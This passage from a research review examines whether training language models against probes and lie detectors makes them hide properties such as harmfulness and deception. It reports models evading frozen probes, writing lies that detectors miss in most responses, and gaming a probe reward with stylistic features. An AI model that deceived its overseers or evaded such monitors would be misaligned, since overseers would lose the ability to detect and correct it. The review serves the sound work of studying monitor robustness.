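*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a version of this contest in which a linear predictor is trained to recover a label and an opponent can delete a limited number of directions from the representation. For linear regression, the opponent wins by using a form of the linear erasure described earlier, which usually leaves the label readable to nonlinear classifiers. A network that won this contest could therefore still encode the label in a form that linear probes can't read.

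But a model trained against a harmfulness probe can stop writing harmful text, which the opponent in this contest cannot do. A developer can refit the probe on a fixed set of labelled examples and apply the penalty only to the model's own responses. The model can then get a low score by writing responses that fall on the harmless side, while keeping harmful and harmless examples linearly separable.

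Training should take whichever route is easier. Nanda similarly argues that gradient descent follows the path of least resistance, so a probe only has to be harder to break than the desired behaviour is to learn. One commenter on the post doubted that refitting the probe changes much, since a model that has so far moved its representations only in linear ways will probably continue to do so. Someone replied that repeated refitting puts much more pressure on the model to stop being probeable at all, and would eventually break probing.

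### Early attempts to hide attributes

Researchers who wanted fairer classifiers tried to produce hidden information on purpose years before the current debate. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a small recurrent network on tweets, for example to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user. A second network, the adversary, learned at the same time to predict the author's race, gender or age from the first network's representation. The first network minimised

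task loss − λ × adversary's loss

where λ sets the strength of the pressure, so it learned to make the adversary fail. The adversary kept learning throughout, much like a probe that a developer keeps updating. The option of changing behaviour was also closed, because nothing the network did could alter who had written a tweet.

The adversary's accuracy stayed near 50%, which is chance on this balanced data. But when Elazar and Goldberg trained a new classifier of the same design on the finished representations, it reached 56% to 63%, depending on the task and attribute. Without an adversary, new classifiers had reached 59% to 72%. Overfitting didn't explain the gap, since new classifiers also beat chance on the adversary's training data. Using five adversaries at once reduced the new classifier's accuracy on one task to 54.8%, but no variant removed all information about the attributes.

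These classifiers were small neural networks. In a closer test of linear hiding, Ravfogel and colleagues trained BERT to predict people's professions from short biographies, with a linear adversary trained to predict gender. The adversary's final accuracy was close to chance, but new classifiers still identified gender correctly 99.2% of the time, compared with 96.9% for a BERT model trained without an adversary.

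Adversarial training failed to hide gender from linear classifiers, even though this was possible with almost no loss of accuracy on professions. When Ravfogel and colleagues deleted a single direction from the ordinary model's representations, accuracy on gender fell to 54.6%, about what you'd get by always guessing the more common gender, while accuracy on professions stayed at 85.1%.

The failure may be due to the training method, since adversarial training is known to be unstable. A later developer with a better method might succeed. The results also show that the score of a probe trained alongside a model is poor evidence about what the model represents, because the model keeps changing and the probe can fall behind. Akbari and colleagues found a related problem with nonlinear classifiers on representations from which earlier methods had supposedly removed information. Reducing the number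 of dimensions first often made the classifiers more accurate, so they had failed mainly because they were hard to train.

### Frozen and updated probes in larger models

The most direct test in language models is *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, from September 2026, which used probes as the only signal for teaching safer behaviour. Two of its models readily complied with harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct, which has no built-in moderation, and a version of Llama 3 8B without its usual tendency to refuse. When a prompt pressured it to, a third model, Qwen3-14B, often output statements it had earlier identified as false.

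At each training step, the model responded to 16 prompts, half of them harmful or deceptive, and the probe scored the activation at every token of the responses. Training minimised

average of max(0, 1 + score) + β × KL

where the KL term measures how far the model's predictions on ordinary instructions have moved from those of the original model. This penalty, with β at 4 or 16, protects the model's general abilities.

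The researchers compared frozen probes with probes that they updated from their current weights or retrained from scratch after every step. They also compared a single linear probe with a nonlinear detector that combined 16 probes on a layer of nonlinear features and flagged a token if any probe fired.

The table gives the results for harmfulness. A judge model scored responses to 40 harmful requests from 0 (harmless) to 1. The AUROC is for a newly trained linear probe at the best layer, tested on 250 held-out examples of each class.

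| Trained against | Mistral: harmfulness | Mistral: fresh AUROC | Llama: harmfulness | Llama: fresh AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Linear probe, frozen | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Linear probe, updated | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Linear probe, retrained | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Nonlinear detector, frozen | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
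| Nonlinear detector, updated | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| Nonlinear detector, retrained | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.86 |

The models evaded the frozen probes much as the gradient argument predicts. The probe loss fell to zero while the models kept complying with many harmful requests. In the runs with a frozen linear probe, the activations for harmful and harmless responses both shifted along −w until the harmful ones crossed the probe's boundary, and the two groups stayed separable throughout.

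With updated or retrained linear probes, most of the harmful behaviour disappeared and the property remained linearly decodable. The rows for these probes are the most relevant to nonlinear hiding, because a nonlinear code would have lowered the score of any linear probe, including a fresh one. The AUROC of fresh probes changed by at most 0.01, which is evidence against Nanda's prediction, at least for training of this length.

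Training against the nonlinear detector lowered the AUROC of fresh linear probes by 0.02 to 0.04 in all six cases. The drop was about as large with a frozen detector as with an updated one, so updating the detector doesn't explain it. Some of the drop may be noise, because an AUROC of 0.87 on 250 examples per class has a standard error of about 0.016. The reported figures come from the best layer. When the researchers retrained the probe after every step, some later layers became harder to probe, but a monitor could have used another layer.

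### How the behaviour changed

The retrained models were less harmful, but they rarely refused outright. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses at the selected checkpoints of the models trained with updated probes. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, explaining that a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish. Other responses appeared to comply but contained nothing usable, and many, particularly from Mistral, became repetitive or incoherent.

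The form of the loss may explain this. The gradient passes through the activations on text the model has already written, but not through its choice of words, so the loss doesn't directly make harmful words less likely or a refusal more likely. The model's behaviour changes only because the update also affects what it writes next. So a probe loss can move a model away from harmful text without specifying what it should write instead.

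The honesty results were clearer. MASK is a benchmark that checks whether a model's answers under pressure contradict its stated beliefs. Qwen3-14B avoided contradicting itself on 47% of MASK prompts before training, 63% after training against an updated linear probe and 70% after training against the nonlinear detector. Its answers stayed coherent after training. When instructed to write an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers, while a retrained one replied that the animal was real.

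These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best checkpoint and scored it on the same 100 prompts. They also give no honesty results for frozen probes, so we can't tell how much updating the probes contributed.

On examples in which a model had been told to lie, fresh linear probes for dishonesty reached AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.99 after training, compared with 0.99 before. On MASK, which tests for lies under pressure, a fresh probe reached only 0.73 before training, and 0.72 or 0.69 afterwards. Training lowered the MASK score only slightly, but the probe wasn't a good detector of these lies to begin with.

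### Whose text the fresh probes read

The fresh probes tested whether the retrained models still recognised harmful or dishonest text, much of which those models had not written themselves. The main examples of harmful responses came from an existing dataset. For another test, the original model wrote the responses. On the original model's responses, the AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.91 for the Mistral model trained against the nonlinear detector, the largest drop in any of the tests. It rose from 0.98 to 1.00 for the corresponding Llama model.

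A monitor has to work on the model's activations while the model is writing. A model could in principle represent harm linearly in other people's text and differently in its own. The training penalty applied only to the model's own responses, so we would expect the most pressure on its representations there. Those representations are also hard to test after successful training, because the model writes few harmful responses for researchers to label.

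The models trained against frozen probes are useful evidence because they continued to write harmful responses. Their activations on harmful and harmless responses stayed separable, but a frozen probe puts little pressure on a model to change how it encodes information. A better test would be a model that keeps its harmful behaviour while training against an updated probe, and no model in this study clearly did so.

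One example suggests that the models hadn't hidden the concept in their own text either. In another of the harmless recipes for a "bomb", a fresh probe scored the word "bomb" highest. But this is only one response, and the probe may have been reacting to the word rather than to anything the model represented about the request.

### Toxicity in a one-billion-parameter model

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) had earlier tried two ways of training against probes in Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model without safety training. They prompted the model to reply to toxic online comments, labeled the replies for toxicity with a text classifier, and fitted linear probes to predict these labels from each reply's average activation.

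In the first method, the model learned to predict toxic comments while a frozen probe's estimate of toxicity added a penalty to the loss. This training raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it, whether the penalty used one probe or ten in rotation. These shares come from only 100 prompts, so the difference between 38% and 35% is three replies.

The penalty may have had so little effect partly because of its form. The gradient of p with respect to the activation is p(1 − p)w, which is about 25 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5, so the penalty barely affects examples where p is close to 0 or 1. But multiplying the penalty by up to 1,000 didn't consistently reduce toxicity either.

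In the second method, Wehner and Fritz used the probe only to select training examples, as other researchers have done with lie detectors. The model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments. They used the probe to pick the least and most toxic reply to each comment, then used preference training to make the least toxic reply more likely relative to the most toxic one. They compared this with using the text classifier to pick the replies.

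| Training | Toxic replies | AUROC, probes used in training | AUROC, fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token training, no probe | 38% | – | 0.958 |
| Probe loss, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.973 |
| Probe loss, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.957 |
| Preferences from text classifier | 11% | – | 0.770 |
| Preferences from one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.926 |
| Preferences from ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.992 |

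Fresh probes worked about as well after training with a probe loss as after training without one. Wehner and Fritz believe that the probe's scores fell while the ranking of toxic and non-toxic replies stayed the same, so that a lower threshold would restore much of the accuracy. This would be another case of the common shift. But the penalty hardly changed the model's behaviour, so the result is weak evidence of what stronger pressure would do.

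Fresh-probe AUROC fell most after training that never used the model's activations. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing replies with a probe encourages the model to keep the features that distinguish toxic from non-toxic text, whereas choosing them with a text classifier doesn't. That is possible, but they ran only one seed per condition and describe the results as noisy. The classifier-trained model also wrote the fewest toxic replies, leaving fewer positive examples for fitting and testing a probe. If the test set had 100 replies, 11 of them toxic, the standard error of an AUROC of 0.770 would be almost 0.09.

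Even if the fall was real, it would not establish that the model had come to represent toxicity in a nonlinear form that linear probes miss. The remaining toxic replies may have been milder and harder to separate from non-toxic ones, and Wehner and Fritz didn't report whether a nonlinear probe could do better.

In the same paper, ten probes fitted on different samples of 500 replies had an average cosine similarity of 0.25, or an angle of about 76°. This low similarity helps explain why evading one probe leaves others working. Suppose the activations vary equally in all directions, and each probe's weights are the direction between the class means plus independent sampling noise. Each probe then has a cosine similarity of √0.25 = 0.5 with the direction between the means. Even if training removed the whole difference between the means along one probe's weights, √(1 − 0.5²), or 87%, of the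 distance between the means would remain.

In the 2026 experiments, the weights of the updated and retrained linear probes rotated by up to about 90° during training. But even probes fitted to the same model can be 76° apart, so some of this rotation may reflect only how many different directions can be used to detect harm, rather than a change in how the model represents it.

### Longer training and less visible properties

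These experiments applied fairly little optimization pressure. The harmfulness runs in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* lasted at most 50 steps of 16 responses, or 800 responses, and the honesty runs lasted 30 steps. Runs this short would have ended before the developer in Nanda's example first refitted the probe, although the researchers refitted theirs after every step. Luo and colleagues found that representations can take orders of magnitude longer to change than behaviour, so a gradual loss of linear readability could easily have gone unnoticed in such short runs.

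The behaviour these runs produced was also fragile. The researchers fine-tuned the Llama models on 400 ordinary, harmless conversations. The harmfulness score of the model trained against the updated nonlinear detector rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while that of the original Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its standard safety training, rose only from 0.11 to 0.12. The probe training may therefore have made only a small change to a model that was still inclined to comply with harmful requests, and lasting changes might require much stronger pressure.

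Both studies trained only low-rank adapters, which limit how each weight matrix can change and so probably favour simple shifts over new encodings. But rank-64 adapters on every attention and feed-forward matrix of Llama 3 8B have about 168 million trainable weights, which seems enough to learn a nonlinear code for one property if training strongly favoured it.

The KL penalty may matter more. If later layers use a linear representation of harm to process ordinary text, scrambling it would change the model's predictions and raise the penalty. A shift that the later layers can ignore or correct would raise it much less. A developer who weakened the penalty to get a larger change in behaviour would also remove some of this protection.

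The most important limit of these experiments is probably that harm and toxicity are visible in the text. Each new token brings evidence of them into the residual stream through its embedding, so a model would have to keep re-encoding that evidence to hide it from linear probes at every layer. The lies used to train the probes were also easier to detect than most, because the prompt included an instruction to deceive. A hidden goal or an unprompted lie might leave no such evidence in the text. The model would then only have to change its own internal representation, which could be much easier. None of the experiments tested a property like this, and the largest model had 14 billion parameters.

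A developer who wanted to train for longer could fit fresh linear and nonlinear probes at regular intervals, without using them in the loss, and stop if their performance diverged. Adding co-trained heads, which Dingeto used to keep chosen facts linearly readable, might also help. Their objective needn't conflict with the probe penalty, because the developer could train the heads on labelled examples and apply the penalty only to the model's own responses.

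## Using a detector to set rewards and preference labels

When a detector only sets rewards or preference labels, training puts much less direct pressure on the model's representations than a probe loss does. In some experiments, the model still learned to write lies that the detector missed.

### How a reward reaches the activations

Reinforcement learning tries to maximise the average reward

J = Σ_y π(y | x) R(y)

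where π(y | x) is the probability that the model answers prompt x with response y, and R(y) is the reward for that response. The gradient that training follows is

Σ_y π(y | x) R(y) ∇ log π(y | x)

where ∇ is the derivative with respect to the network's weights. The detector supplies only the number R(y). The probe's weights w, which set the direction of the push in a probe loss, appear nowhere in this expression.

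If the detector reads the activations of the model being trained, the reward R depends on the model's weights as well as on the text. The full gradient then has a second term, Σ_y π(y | x) ∇R(y), which would act much like a probe loss, but standard reinforcement learning leaves it out. A re-encoding that hid lies from the detector without changing the text would raise the reward, but the update has no term that favours it, because training only compares different texts.

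Training can still change the detector's reading by changing the words the model writes, because early words affect later activations. If a certain opening lowers the detector's score for the rest of the response, training will make that opening more common.

By contrast, a developer who trains 16 versions of a model and then keeps the one with the lowest probe score does select between representations. But picking one of 16 can make any outcome at most 16 times as likely. If one run in a million produced nonlinear hiding, the chosen model would have it at most 16 times in a million.

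### Preference learning

In preference learning, a model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for which one is better. Developers often use the labels to train a reward model, a second network that scores responses. The main model then writes its own responses, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring ones more likely. This is on-policy training. Off-policy training uses responses that already exist. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), an off-policy method, skips the reward model and makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the other.

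On-policy training can find high-scoring responses that nobody put in the data, whereas off-policy training has little opportunity to explore. On-policy training usually maximises

reward − β × KL

This is the same kind of KL penalty as in the probe-loss experiments. The reference model is normally the model as it was just before this stage. DPO has a corresponding coefficient, β.

### When models learned to lie past the detector

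*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies a developer with two kinds of labeller. Cheap labellers prefer a lie if they don't notice it, and expensive ones recognise lies and reject them. To save money, the developer sends the expensive labellers only the responses that a lie detector flags.

Their dataset has 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful response, and a deceptive response. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. Cundy and Gleave used 5% of the examples to fit a logistic regression to the middle-layer activations of Llama 3.1 8B at the end of each response. They varied its threshold to control what share of lies it caught.

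They simulated the labellers by giving an undetected lie a reward of 2, a truthful response 1 and a detected lie −1. A labeller prefers a response with reward R₁ to one with reward R₂ with probability

e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

so an undetected lie beats the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie 12% of the time.

Under these rewards, a model that lied indiscriminately would earn less than one that told the truth. If the detector catches a share t of lies, the average lie earns 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t, which is less than the reward of 1 for the truth when t is above one third. The detectors in these experiments caught at least half of the lies in the dataset, so a model could gain from lying only by finding lies that were unusually hard to detect.

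On-policy training produced lies that the detector missed. When the detector caught less than about 70% of the dataset's lies, more than 85% of the trained models' responses were deceptive. Training with a detector that caught 57% led to lies in 93 of 100 test responses, and almost all of those lies scored below the detector's threshold. Training with one that caught 95% led to lies in only 8 of 100.

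A strong KL penalty also kept models honest. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, deception fell towards zero as the penalty's coefficient, β, increased, but when β was below 0.05, about 90% of responses were undetected lies. The penalty mattered much less with a detector that caught 91%, and Cundy and Gleave suggest this is because the reward model was trained on too few undetected lies to learn what they had in common.

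Models trained off-policy with DPO deceived in less than 25% of responses at realistic detection rates, which is not clearly an improvement on the original model's 22%. But DPO did little to increase deception, even though the labels favoured undetected lies.

### Evasion without new internal geometry

The deception rates above 85% look like strong evidence that models learn to hide from probes. They say very little about hidden representations, however, because the detector read the original model's activations, not the trained model's. Its score was

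s = w·h₀(x, y) + b

where h₀(x, y) is the original model's activation for the prompt and response. The original model never changed, so the score depended only on the text. The trained model could have scrambled its own activations completely without affecting s.

The detector also scored only the dataset's responses, and reinforcement learning used a reward model trained on the resulting labels. Evasion therefore meant writing text that the detector misjudged, which required no new geometry in the model's representations. Cundy and Gleave counted the lies with a language model that could still recognise them when given the background facts.

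The evasion was also fairly shallow. In the run with 93 lies, many responses scored well above typical truthful ones, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also caused more false alarms. The shift under frozen probes was similarly shallow, in that training stopped once the scores had crossed the boundary.

### Larger models and a fresh probe

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski et al., 2026) repeated the on-policy experiments with Llama models of 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models of up to 32 billion. It held each model's KL divergence from its reference near 0.15 so that all the models could move about equally far. With a detector that caught 99% of lies during labelling, the share of responses that were undetected lies was 34% for the smallest Llama model and 14% for the largest.

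The largest model had only one training run. Larger models were also more honest before any of this training, when about 80% of the smallest models' responses were deceptive, compared with less than 20% of the largest models'. But Hollinsworth and colleagues measured undetected deception at a fixed threshold that was stricter than the 99% detector's, so that detector would probably have flagged some of the remaining lies.

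In the test most relevant to this question, they also fitted new linear probes to the activations of the trained 8B and 70B Llama models and measured undetected deception again. If training had moved deception into a nonlinear code, the new probes should have missed more lies than the original ones, but the results matched within error at every detector setting.

But the new probes didn't catch noticeably more lies either. They were fitted to the dataset's lies, not to the evasive lies that the trained models wrote. The trained models may represent their own lies along a different direction, in a nonlinear form, or hardly at all. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could label the evasive lies and fit linear and nonlinear probes to them. There would be plenty of examples, because the 8B model trained with a 70% detector deceived in about three quarters of its responses.

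### Lies that nobody asked for

Even without any training against it, the detector missed most lies that the models told without being instructed to deceive. Hollinsworth and colleagues collected the models' own responses, and most of the lies came from prompts that included such an instruction, but 271 of the 8B model's lies and 122 of the 70B model's did not. The detector flagged only 9% of these uninstructed lies from the 8B model and 2% from the 70B model. The researchers also paired each lie with a truthful response to the same question. The detector scored the lie higher in at least 90% of pairs for instructed lies, but in only 53% to 72% for uninstructed ones, depending on the model and the detector's training data.

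Here linear probes failed on ordinarily trained models, so this result bears more directly on the main question than the evasion results do, but it is still weak evidence of nonlinear hiding. Many of the unprompted lies misled by omission or euphemism, and some disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful response. The detectors were also trained mostly on blunter lies. A probe fitted to unprompted lies might work much better, though 122 examples is a small training set.

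Mismatched training data caused false alarms as well. This table from the same project gives the share of truthful responses that detectors flagged when set to catch 90% of lies:

| Data used to fit the detector | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the preference training | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43–67% |
| Simple true and false facts | 14% | – |

Fitting the detector to text from other models caused similar trouble. When set for a high detection rate, it flagged more than half of all truthful responses written by the 8B model itself. At that rate, the developer would have to send so many truthful responses to expensive labellers that the detector would save little money. Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend matching the detector's training data to the text that the developer will use for fine-tuning.

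### Probe scores as rewards against hallucination

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probe scores directly as rewards to reduce hallucinations, the false claims that language models make up, in Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. One pair of probes located factual claims in the model's answers and estimated whether each was false. When a claim looked false, the model could keep it, retract it or correct it. Two more probes scored the retractions and corrections. The reward combined these scores with the base model's judgement of whether the text was legible and on topic. Having a stronger model check each correction with web searches would have cost about 90 times as much.

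After 360 training steps, the whole system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Most of the improvement came from the corrections, which removed some false claims and, because they stayed in the text, made later claims more accurate. The trained model alone accounted for only 10 of the 58 percentage points. It made about 63 checkable claims per answer both before and after training, so its improvement did not come from saying less.

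The probes still worked on the trained model. Prasad and colleagues had that model write 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim and used the reward probes to choose the best. The share of successful corrections was essentially the same whether the probes read the original model's activations or the trained model's. Reusing the original probes is a stricter test of whether the representations had moved than training new ones. But these probes use attention to combine information from many tokens, so the result doesn't directly show that a linear probe would have worked. The comparison also comes from a single training run.

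Goodfire, the company behind the research, concludes more broadly in its web summary, *Features as Rewards*, that changing behaviour was far easier than changing representations. The experiment provides little support for this comparison, because the reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model during training, so changing the trained model's representations could not have raised the reward unless the text changed too. The model could have written corrections that fooled the probes, but it apparently didn't, since a separate model with web search confirmed that more of its corrections were successful. Goodfire calls the result "only a first data point".

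### Rewards from the model's own activations

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a small Stanford course project, tested a reward that did depend on the activations of the model in training. Yeung and Ramaswamy first used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, rewarding it only for correct answers to a puzzle about combining a few numbers to reach a target. This training made correctness easier to read linearly. A linear probe at the end of the model's reasoning could then predict whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.98, up from about 0.91.

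Yeung and Ramaswamy then used the probe's score as the reward, and the model's accuracy fell by 25 percentage points. The model had learned to produce stylistic features that had accompanied correct answers in the probe's training data. Multiplying the probe's score by the verdict of an exact checker prevented the collapse, because a wrong answer could no longer get a high reward. The exploit they identified was therefore in the text, as the gradient formula would suggest, even though the probe was on the model's own activations. This is weak evidence, though, because it comes from one very small model.

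Cundy and Gleave cite similar evasion by models trained against monitors of their written reasoning, which again concerns what a model writes.

A harder test would refit a linear probe to the model's current activations throughout a long run of reinforcement learning. It would reward the model for low probe scores on a property that the text doesn't reveal, such as a hidden goal. In the lie-detector experiments, the background facts always exposed the lie. With a hidden goal, two responses could be identical whether or not the model had the goal, so the reward could not favour one over the other based on the text. Training would then have no direct way to produce a nonlinear code for the goal, although changes made for other reasons could still affect how the model represents it.
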